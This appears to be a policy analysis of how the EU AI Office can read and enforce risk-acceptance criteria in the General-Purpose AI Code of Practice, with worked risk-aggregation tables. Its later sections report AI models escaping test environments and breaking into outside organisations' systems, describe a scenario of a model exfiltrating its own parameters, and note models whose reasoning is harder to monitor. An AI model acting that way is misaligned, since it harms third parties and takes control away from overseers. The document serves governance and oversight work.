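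The researchers acknowledge most of this. They write that the dashboard is not a complete measure of systemic risk or of legal compliance, and anyone can click through to see which benchmarks a score is based on. Users may still infer more from a score than it supports. In a small survey, 20 of 21 people said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

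### Whether anyone should rank the risks

The most developed case for common units comes from Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They worry that companies with incomparable thresholds can all claim to be equally careful while the least careful puts pressure on the others to relax. Their example is from April 2026. In a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI treated its model as having crossed a cyber threshold and added safeguards. The stronger model crossed no threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because the policy had none for cyber offence. (They don't discuss Anthropic's separate compliance framework, which does cover it.)

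One proposal is to measure misuse by expected harm, which is the number of attacks per year times the chance that an attack succeeds times the harm from each success. The increase due to AI is the difference between expected harm with the model and without it. For a model like Mythos Preview with open public access, the estimate is about $68 billion of extra cyber harm a year.

That number is very rough. It depends on an estimate of the total cost of cybercrime, which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and that uncertainty alone means the result could be between about $14 billion and $136 billion. Most of the other inputs are the researchers' illustrative guesses, and the calculation leaves out any benefit from defenders using the same AI. But a rough number can be good enough here, because even the bottom of the range is far above the $1 billion a year the researchers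 use as a reference point. On their central figures, safeguards would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access to bring the harm down to that level, which gives an auditor a specific figure to check.

The $1 billion here is a yearly total, whereas California's threshold applies to a single incident. Nearly three quarters of the $68 billion comes from phishing, ordinary malware and similar attacks, few of which would cause close to $1 billion in harm each. A provider that looked only for single catastrophes would miss most of the harm in this estimate.

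However, the proposal does little to help compare different risks. Anterola and colleagues measure the harm from biological attacks in casualties and don't convert these into dollars because the conversion is "contestable", though they note that it remains possible. They also find too little evidence to estimate how many such attacks there would be or how many people each would harm, so they have no total to compare with the cyber figure. They measure automated AI research by its effect on the pace of AI progress, not by harm, and they don't cover manipulation.

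The most practical part of their proposal is that every company should add safeguards once its model can complete the whole simulated network attack at all, given a fixed computing budget and enough attempts to rule out a fluke. This would make providers comparable on one risk without requiring a common unit, such as a value in euros for a life.

There is also a reasonable case for leaving the four risks unranked. Under the Code, each risk must be acceptable by itself, so a provider can't excuse an unacceptable cyber risk by showing that its CBRN risk is worse. A single scale could do harm if it encouraged providers to offset one risk against another, or if manipulation was ignored because nobody could place it on the scale. A single number also hides the choices behind it, which is the main concern of *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026). For example, when OpenAI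 tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model could have done the tasks it refused. That is a cautious choice, but a provider that counted refusals as failures would report lower scores for an identical model. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points where such judgements arise, so that outsiders can compare providers' decisions without the Office imposing one answer.

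Even when risks are left unranked, providers rank them in practice by deciding how many testers to hire for each one. OpenAI says it puts biological tests ahead of chemical ones because the potential harm is greater. A provider that never compares cyber offence with CBRN in writing still has to compare them when it sets its budget, and nobody else can check that comparison.

A provider could avoid the main problems with both approaches by giving each estimate in its natural unit (deaths, euros, or votes changed), always per year and with a range. If it ranked one risk above another, it could also state the value at which the order would reverse. In the worked example, it would report 10 expected deaths and €100 million, and add that it gives priority to CBRN because it values a life at more than €10 million. Someone who disagreed would then know which number to dispute. Measure 3.4 allows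 this but doesn't require it.

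## What "overall systemic risk" requires

A provider must reach a conclusion about all of its risks together, even if it never ranks them. Measure 4.1 of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, uses the phrase "the overall systemic risk" three times. The provider must describe how it will determine whether this risk is acceptable, justify how its criteria ensure that it is, and then make the determination for each model.

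The Code gives no method for assessing "overall systemic risk". Its glossary explains "appropriate" and "including", but not this phrase. Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of each risk but not of the total. Measure 4.1 requires tiers or other criteria only for "each identified systemic risk".

### Where the phrase may come from

The drafts published by the European Commission do little to clarify "overall systemic risk". Under the December 2024 draft's rules on evaluating risk, providers would compare their results with tiers for each risk. The closest that draft came to an overall test was an assessment of "the residual risk posed by the model". The March 2025 draft's commitment on risk acceptance refers only to "the systemic risks", in the plural.

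A more likely model is Article 9 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. It requires both the remaining risk from each hazard and the "overall residual risk" of the system to be acceptable. The Act doesn't define that phrase either, but the wording suggests that the two are judged separately.

*Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026) introduced the first scholarly commentary on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI. The commentary sets out the strongest arguments on each side where a provision is ambiguous, and it starts with the chapter that contains Article 55. But Article 55 mentions only "systemic risks", so the meaning of "overall systemic risk" depends mostly on the Code's own text, which allows at least three readings.

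### If every risk is acceptable, so is the whole

On the simplest reading, the Code requires nothing more of a provider that has found each risk acceptable. Two passages give this reading some support. The provider applies its criteria "to each identified systemic risk" to determine whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, which could imply that the overall result follows from the individual ones. Measure 4.2, which sets the conditions for going ahead, also refers only to "the systemic risks stemming from the model".

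This reading makes the words "and the overall systemic risk" redundant. Deleting them from all three places would leave providers' duties unchanged, and the required justification would be one sentence long and identical for every provider. Although drafters sometimes repeat themselves out of caution, here they attached a separate duty of justification to the phrase. The recitals also call for a "purposive interpretation", one that serves the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and a reading that adds no assessment hardly serves that aim.

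It would also make the amount of risk a provider may accept depend on how the Code divides risks into categories. Suppose a provider accepts up to a 1% chance per year of severe harm from each listed risk. The Code lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks as one entry, so the limit for all four together is 1%. If the Code listed them separately, the provider could accept 1% for each, or up to 4% in total, for the same model.

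### A total with its own limit

The second reading treats overall risk as a sum. Suppose that each of the four specified risks has a 1% chance per year of causing severe harm. (All the figures in this section are invented, unless a source is named.) If the four are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.039, or about 3.9%

A provider with a limit of 1% per risk passes four times. If it also has an overall limit of 2%, it fails, because its total is almost twice that. But the total depends on how the risks are linked:

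| How the four harms are linked | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of all four in a year | Overall limit of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never happen in the same year | 4% | None | Fails |
| Independent | About 3.9% | 1 in 100 million | Fails |
| Always happen together | 1% | 1% | Passes |

The provider can avoid working out the links by setting stricter limits for the individual risks. With 0.5% for each, the total can't exceed 2% in any of these cases. This also answers the textual argument for the first reading. Criteria for single risks can ensure that the overall risk is acceptable, but only if the provider chooses them with the total in mind. If it later identified a fifth systemic risk, it would have to lower each limit to 0.4% or justify a higher total.

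The last row of the table shows a weakness in this kind of limit. The model passes when the harms always occur together, although this is the only case with a serious chance of four disasters in one year. Every row averages 0.04 severe harms per year. Four disasters at once could easily be worse than four spread over several decades, because hospitals, governments and security teams would have to deal with all four at the same time.

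The Code can't require a numerical total either, because it accepts estimates in words, and "moderate" can't be added to "critical". Most numerical estimates can't be added together either, because they lack a common unit. The example avoids this problem by counting events, but it assumes that "severe" is equally bad for all four risks. OpenAI's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion could serve as a common definition for some of them, but hardly for manipulation.

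### Risks that set off other risks

On the third reading, the overall test is a judgement about what the separate tests miss, mainly how risks affect one another. This reading doesn't require measuring the risks in a common unit, and it gives the Code's extra wording about overall risk a purpose.

The best support for it is in Appendix 1.2.2, where Samwald and colleagues list "compounding or cascading" among the characteristics that count towards a finding of systemic risk. Such a risk, they write, "can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions". The European Commission's December 2024 text had described cascades more loosely, as events that spread through several layers of systems or society. But it defined loss of human oversight partly by its potential to cause other systemic risks, so the drafters were evidently aware that the categories overlap.

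The appendix helps providers screen unlisted risks, not decide whether a risk is acceptable. Nothing expressly requires a provider to ask whether one of the four specified risks could set off another. The overall test is the most natural place to ask that question.

METR's August 2025 template for a Framework includes several scenarios that span more than one risk category. In one, a model finds security flaws in the computers that host it and uses them to send out a copy of its own parameters. The model itself, or whoever obtains the copy, can then run it without the original safeguards. A test of hacking skill would measure the first half of this scenario, and a test for loss of control would measure the second. In another scenario, a state steals a model and uses it to speed up AI research for malicious purposes, which creates further systemic risks.

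A cascade can also push a single risk over its limit. Suppose a provider's cyber team considers only human attackers and estimates a 1% chance per year of a severe attack, just within the limit. Another team puts the chance of loss of control at 1%. If a model that escaped control had a 30% chance of carrying out a severe cyberattack, this would add about 0.3 percentage points to the cyber risk, bringing it to about 1.3%, which is over the limit.

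The cyber team should have included the 0.3 points in its estimate, because a complete estimate of cyber risk covers attacks by an escaped model. There would then be no interaction left for an overall test to find. In practice, though, different people assess each risk with different tests, so someone has to check that no scenario has been missed. Even four perfect estimates wouldn't show whether the harms are likely to occur separately or together.

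### Several risks behind one safeguard

Risks that never trigger each other can still be linked if the same safeguard protects against them. Many of the Code's example safeguards cover several risks, including filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and limiting access to vetted users. If someone finds a general way around such a filter, it may stop working against bioweapons, hacking and propaganda at the same time.

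Suppose that one filter protects against the three risks that mainly involve misuse: CBRN, cyber offence and manipulation. The filter has a 2% chance of failing each year. While it works, there is no severe harm. If it fails, each risk has a 50% chance of causing severe harm, independently of the others. The annual chance of severe harm from each risk is then 2% × 50% = 1%, the same as if each had its own filter with the same failure rate, but the combined results are very different.

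| | One shared filter | Three independent filters |
|---|---|---|
| Each risk | 1% | 1% |
| At least one severe harm in a year | 1.75% | About 3% |
| All three in the same year | 1 in 400 | 1 in 1 million |

The shared filter makes a year with three disasters 2,500 times as likely as three separate filters do. Testing each risk separately can't reveal this, because each risk is 1% in both columns. Under a 2% limit on the chance of at least one severe harm, the provider with the shared filter would pass and the one with three separate filters would fail. A provider that relied only on a total like this could therefore choose the arrangement more likely to produce all three disasters in one year.

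Protection against theft raises the same problem. METR's August template sets the same minimum security level for its tiers on cyber offence, chemical and biological weapons, and automated AI research. That level should stop most malicious attackers from stealing a model's parameters. Using the same minimum is reasonable because there is only one set of parameters to protect, but one successful theft would remove the provider's control over all three risks. The template has a separate tier for models that could sabotage work inside the company, partly because sabotage would "disrupt processes for managing systemic risks overall".

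The Code's safety margin allows for people bypassing or disabling safeguards, but the provider applies it to one risk at a time. If three risks depend on the same filter, the provider could correctly allow for a 2% failure rate in each assessment without noticing that all three describe the same failure.

### Which reading fits best

The third reading fits the text best. It gives the phrase a distinct effect, works with estimates expressed in words, and uses information the provider must consider anyway. Its weakness is that a test based on judgement, with no set limit, is easy to pass. A provider could write that it had considered interactions and found none that mattered, and the Code's wording would give an outsider little basis for challenging that claim.

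The second and third readings are also compatible. A provider that quantifies its risks could set a limit for the total and then look separately for cascades and shared safeguards. A provider that uses ratings such as "moderate" may only be able to judge how its risks interact. It could still adopt a simple rule, such as not releasing a model with three risks rated just below the limit unless it has examined how they are linked.

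"Overall systemic risk" seems to cover one model at a time, because Measure 4.1 is about the risks "stemming from the model". In the glossary, though, "model" generally means all the versions that together constitute the risk, including the most advanced, the most widely used, and those with few safeguards. An overall judgement about Anthropic's newest models would therefore have to cover both Fable, the public version, and Mythos, the version for vetted users.

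"Overall systemic risk" probably doesn't include the sum of the risks from a company's different models, even if the company sells five and each has a total risk just under 2%. Interactions between models are harder to exclude, because METR's template warns that users can divide a harmful task into harmless-looking requests and send them to several models, and the Code lists interactions with other AI models among the sources of systemic risk.

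### What METR and the providers have written

METR noted in August 2025 that the Code prescribes no particular way to judge what the template then called "aggregate risk", but does require some process. It pointed to three possible sources of one:

- a limit on a particular outcome, such as a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure;
- a list of severe outcomes to avoid, such as the failure of critical infrastructure;
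- a suggestion from NIST, the US standards agency, to multiply or otherwise combine a risk's impact and its likelihood.

The first two examples are useful because they start from the harm instead of the risk category. A power grid could fail after a criminal used the model to attack it, or after the model attacked it without instructions. A limit on grid failures covers both cases, whereas the Code puts the first under cyber offence and the second probably under loss of control. But neither example shows how to combine a grid failure with an epidemic when assessing overall risk.

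The November 2025 version uses the term "overall risk" and keeps only the NIST suggestion. This is the least helpful of the three here, since multiplying impact by likelihood scores one risk without combining it with others. METR's template does improve on the Code in one respect, because it states outright that the company won't proceed if "individual or overall systemic risks are unacceptable", while Measure 4.2 leaves the overall test to a cross-reference. The template also has internal and external reviewers examine the proposed decision, and they could look for links that the separate teams had missed. But METR offers the document as an example, not a recommendation, and it contains no criterion for the overall risk.

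OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published tiers for particular risks but none for total risk, though their full Frameworks may contain an overall test. Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to the first reading, because a model just below every capability level and one far below them all both pass in the same way. OpenAI can't yet calculate a complete total because it estimates probability and severity for only three of the four risks.

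Such a test can be short. A provider could list its safeguards in the rows of a table and its risks in the columns, then mark which risks each safeguard protects against. If a safeguard has several marks, its failure would affect several risks at once, and the provider could estimate how likely that failure is and what would follow. If a model depends heavily on one filter, the Model Report should list that filter's failure among the conditions that would undermine the case for release, along with every risk the failure would expose.

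## How the AI Office can check a provider's criteria

Outsiders can rarely tell from a provider's public documents whether its tiers are too high or its safety margins too small. The AI Office can judge this better, because the Code entitles it to the provider's full reasoning, and since August 2026 it has been able to demand more. It is less clear what the Office can do about criteria it considers too lax.

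### What the Office receives

Besides the unredacted Framework, the provider sends the Office a Model Report. The most important part for checking criteria is Measure 7.2, in which Samwald and colleagues require:

- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins;
- the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold;
- an account of how the company decided to proceed, and whether independent evaluators or other outsiders influenced the decision.

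Even if the Office lets the provider deliver the full report late, the provider must send this part "without delay" in the interim version. That version doesn't have to include the test results, so for up to three weeks the Office may have the provider's argument without most of the evidence.

The full report contains all relevant test results, an explanation of how testers scored them, and any available reports by outside evaluators. The Office can also ask for evidence of the provider's "key decisions" about risk. In the earlier example of a model that scored 48% on a hacking test, this evidence might show whether the provider chose a 10-point margin before or after it saw the score.

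The Office doesn't approve models under the Code. A provider may deliver its report on the day of release and doesn't have to wait for an answer, so the Office will often check the criteria for a model people are already using.

The Office does not automatically learn when a provider fails to follow its own Framework. The provider must record each failure, and the reason for it, in its regular review of the Framework. The Code requires the provider to send the Office the Framework and any updates, but not this review, so the Office may have to ask for it.

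### What the public sees

Under Measure 10.2, a provider has to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer than a reference model. Even when the Code requires this summary, the provider can keep most of its reasoning private.

| Part of the Model Report | What the AI Office gets | What the public summary must include |
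|---|---|---|
| Why the risks are acceptable | A detailed justification | Nothing specific |
| Safety margins | Details of each margin | Nothing specific |
| What would undermine the justification | The foreseeable conditions | Nothing specific |
| Results of the risk assessment | All relevant test results, with samples | A high-level description |
| Safeguards | All of them, with their limitations | A high-level description |

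There is good reason to keep some of this secret, because an exact account of how a filter fails would help people get around it. Publishing the size of a safety margin carries little of that risk. In the hacking example, the public might learn that the model had stayed below the tier, but not that it would have been above the tier with a margin of 15 points instead of 10.

### The powers in force since August 2026

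The Commission exercises its enforcement powers through the AI Office. The table shows how each power could help it check acceptance criteria.

| Power | Possible use |
|---|---|
| Request documents and information (Article 91) | Ask why a provider chose a particular tier or margin |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | Test whether a model has reached a tier that the provider says it hasn't |
| Request corrective measures (Article 93) | Ask for stronger safeguards, or for the provider to restrict or withdraw the model |
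| Impose fines (Article 101) | Penalise a breach of the Act or a misleading answer |

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The higher amount is the limit, so the €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The Office has few people to do this work. The Next Web put the enforcing unit at 36 staff in July 2026. Those staff have to deal with all the large developers, some of which release a new model every few weeks.

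### Can the Office reject criteria as too lax?

On a narrow reading of the Code, the Office can only check that a provider has criteria, has justified them and follows them. The Code sets no limit on risk and has no procedure for approving a Framework. Martino Lena points out that even where the Code requires a justification, providers have discretion over what counts as an adequate one.

The Code's wording supports a stronger role for the AI Office. Measure 4.1 requires tiers to be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so merely having a tier is not enough. The Framework as a whole must also be "state-of-the-art", which means at the forefront of research, governance and technology and beyond "best practice". Under the recitals, appropriate measures will often have to meet at least this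 standard, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk.

How far these words reach depends on what is wrong with the criteria. Three invented cases show the difference:

- **A useless tier.** A provider's only unreached cyber tier begins when a model can shut down every power grid in Europe at once. This tier can't help anyone manage the risk from the next few models, so the Office could reject it as inappropriate.
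- **An outlier.** A provider sets its tier at 60% on a hacking test, while all its competitors use 40% on the same test. The Office could reasonably say that this Framework isn't state of the art, unless the provider can explain the difference.
- **An open gamble.** A provider uses the best available methods, estimates a 2% chance per year that its model contributes to an attack that kills 1,000 people, and declares this acceptable. The Office may be appalled, but the Code doesn't specify that 2% is too high.

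The second case becomes much harder if every provider uses 60%. The glossary defines best practice as the methods that providers themselves accept as best, so if they are all lax, the standard falls for all of them. The state of the art is broader than providers' own practice, so the Office could cite academic research or the practice of other industries. But research offers more guidance on how to measure a risk than on how much of it to accept.

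In the third case, the Office would do better to rely on the AI Act itself. Following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, and Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, not merely to have criteria for them. Under Article 93, the Commission can also ask for safeguards if its own evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It wouldn't have to show that the provider had broken its own rules or that those rules were inappropriate, but it would need evidence about the model, and gathering that would be a lot of work for 36 people.

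The Office can therefore probably reject some criteria as too lax, but its case is strongest when the criteria are badly designed and weakest when a provider has simply chosen to accept a lot of risk. A court might disagree about which criteria the Office can reject.

### Guidance on reading the Code

Official guidance could make such disputes less likely. On 28 October 2026, the EU's Publications Office released the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). It interprets Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The interpretation is based on the text's ordinary meaning, context and purpose, and on general principles of EU law. The document also draws on other safety-critical industries and ends with practical recommendations, including a detailed checklist.

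Commitment 8 is indirectly relevant to acceptance criteria. A provider can satisfy it by making an executive responsible for supporting and monitoring risk management, provided that this person doesn't also run research or product development. Such an executive has less reason to favour lenient criteria, although they still work for the company that wants to release the model.

It is unclear whether the Commission has produced anything similar on the criteria themselves, where the same methods would be useful. One of the principles in the October report is *effet utile*, which says courts should read a provision in a way that gives it practical effect. If even a useless tier satisfied Measure 4.1, the word "appropriate" would have no effect, so this principle favours letting the Office reject such a tier.

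The AI Office could change what providers have to do by issuing guidance on this point, without an amendment to the Code, because Signatories recognise that the chapter must be interpreted in accordance with AI Office guidance on the AI Act. It is unclear whether the October report counts as such guidance, since its stated purpose is to answer a research question.

### The first information requests

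The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the requests went to providers of general-purpose models, with additional questions about Article 55 for those whose models have systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative and thinks it now expects them to have their documents ready. The Office has also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, through which it could learn what a provider leaves out of a Model Report.

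Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen confirmed to Euractiv that the powers had been used for the first time, but didn't name the recipients (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In October she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). She didn't mention acceptance criteria, though the Article 55 questions may have covered them. The three topics concern facts that the Office can check, such as whether a model runs in an environment it can't break out of. That is a sensible place for a small unit to start, but a provider could answer every such question well and still have a tier that is far too high.

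### The incidents of summer 2026

The question about containment had become urgent. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

The incidents don't fit neatly into one of the Code's categories. They were cyberattacks that required hacking skills, but the Code's cyber offence category is mainly about helping malicious actors, and nobody had asked the models to attack an outside organisation.

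Loss of control fits better, because it covers people losing the ability to "reliably direct" a model. Several civil society groups use this label in an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A model that breaks into another organisation during a test is hardly under reliable direction. A company could reply that its staff could still shut the agents down and that the real fault was a badly secured test, but the definition doesn't require all control to be lost.

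The label affects which criteria the provider applies. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control describe general skill and the ability to avoid detection, so a model below the top tier could still cause an incident like this. A provider that looked only at the tier might conclude that nothing had changed. A better assessment would treat the escape as loss of control and use the model's cyber tier to judge how much damage an escaped model could do.

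Some duties apply whichever label the provider chooses. A Signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the Office within five days of learning that its model was involved. A serious incident or near miss can also be a reason to update the Model Report, even if it involved a "similar model" from another company. For example, Google might have to reconsider its justification because of what happened at OpenAI if Google's models have similar abilities and its tests have similar weaknesses.

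### Do the rules reach internal testing?

The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the incidents in October. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) first reported the legal dispute that followed. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the AI Act until a model is placed on the market or put into service, and both incidents happened during testing.

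Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a disagreement, reported by Euronews, over whether the Act applies when a model escapes during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and called it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU.

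Scannell seems to have the better argument on the wording. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of business, and when an agent escapes, nobody has supplied it. The Commission's argument fits the purpose of the exclusion better, since the exclusion is meant to protect research and there is little reason for it to cover a break-in at another company. Under the Act, the exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. That provision is about planned trials, but it suggests that the legislators meant to protect only work that stays in the laboratory.

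*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for the Cambridge Commentary, argues that the Act can apply once a company puts a model into use for its own staff, unless it developed and uses the model solely for scientific research. Testing before that point is arguably outside the Act. According to Freshfields, Commission guidelines also count some internal use as placing a model on the market. An AI agent that writes a company's code might therefore fall under the Act while the same agent in a test doesn't, although either could escape the company's control.

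The Code seems to go further, because Signatories promise to assess risk during development and to continue developing a model only if its risks are acceptable. Pistillo cites these passages as pre-release duties for models the Act already covers, and warns against using them to decide whether the Act covers internal models. If a company never releases a model, the promise may have little legal force, since the Code is a way to show compliance with an Act that might not apply to that model.

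The Office can avoid much of this dispute when the provider releases a model in the EU, because the provider must justify the release in its Model Report in light of everything it knows, including past incidents. The Office could then ask how an escape during testing had changed the provider's estimates, tiers or margins, and reject a justification that didn't account for the escape. It wouldn't need to show that the test itself broke the law.

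#### Where the case stands

The Commission already seems to be asking questions of this kind. According to Uuk's newsletter of 24 November, which cites the news outlet Rapporteur, the Commission asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

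*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or slip to January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. As of 6 December, the Commission's official position was that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had not found that either company had broken the Act.

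### Making providers' choices visible

Martino Lena's proposed public list of judgement calls is meant to let the AI Office see more of the choices behind a provider's criteria, even if it can't easily overrule those criteria. The list would follow the stages of the Code, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. At each stage, the Office would mark where a provider has to make a choice that better science can't settle, and the provider would explain what it chose and on what principle.

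One of Martino Lena's examples is OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI treated the model's alignment as the main safeguard and said it wouldn't accept a further loss of monitorability. Better tests could show how much monitorability had declined, but they couldn't determine how much decline is acceptable. Under the proposal, every provider would have to state the limit it sets.

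For acceptance criteria, the list could include the baseline for measuring uplift, the size of each safety margin, and whether the provider set that margin before testing. The Office could then identify outlier providers, which it needs to do to argue that a Framework isn't state of the art. Martino Lena suggests adding the list at the next revision of the Code and notes that the Office could draft a first version from public documents.

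Martino Lena's proposal has a drawback that follows from the Code's definitions. If all providers publish their margins and most are small, a careful company may see that it can reduce its own, and small margins may come to count as best practice. To prevent this, the Office would sometimes have to say which choices it considers too weak, which the proposal allows.

A list also depends on providers describing their choices honestly. The Office is exploring embedded evaluations, which could be one way to check. In these, independent experts work inside a company for an extended period with access much like an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, announces a workshop on the subject in January 2027, where the topics include whether evaluators should see internal-only models, incident records and logs of internal use. Evaluators with that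 access could find out when a company chose its safety margin and whether anyone had argued for a larger one. They could also examine models that the company never releases, if it agreed to let them in.
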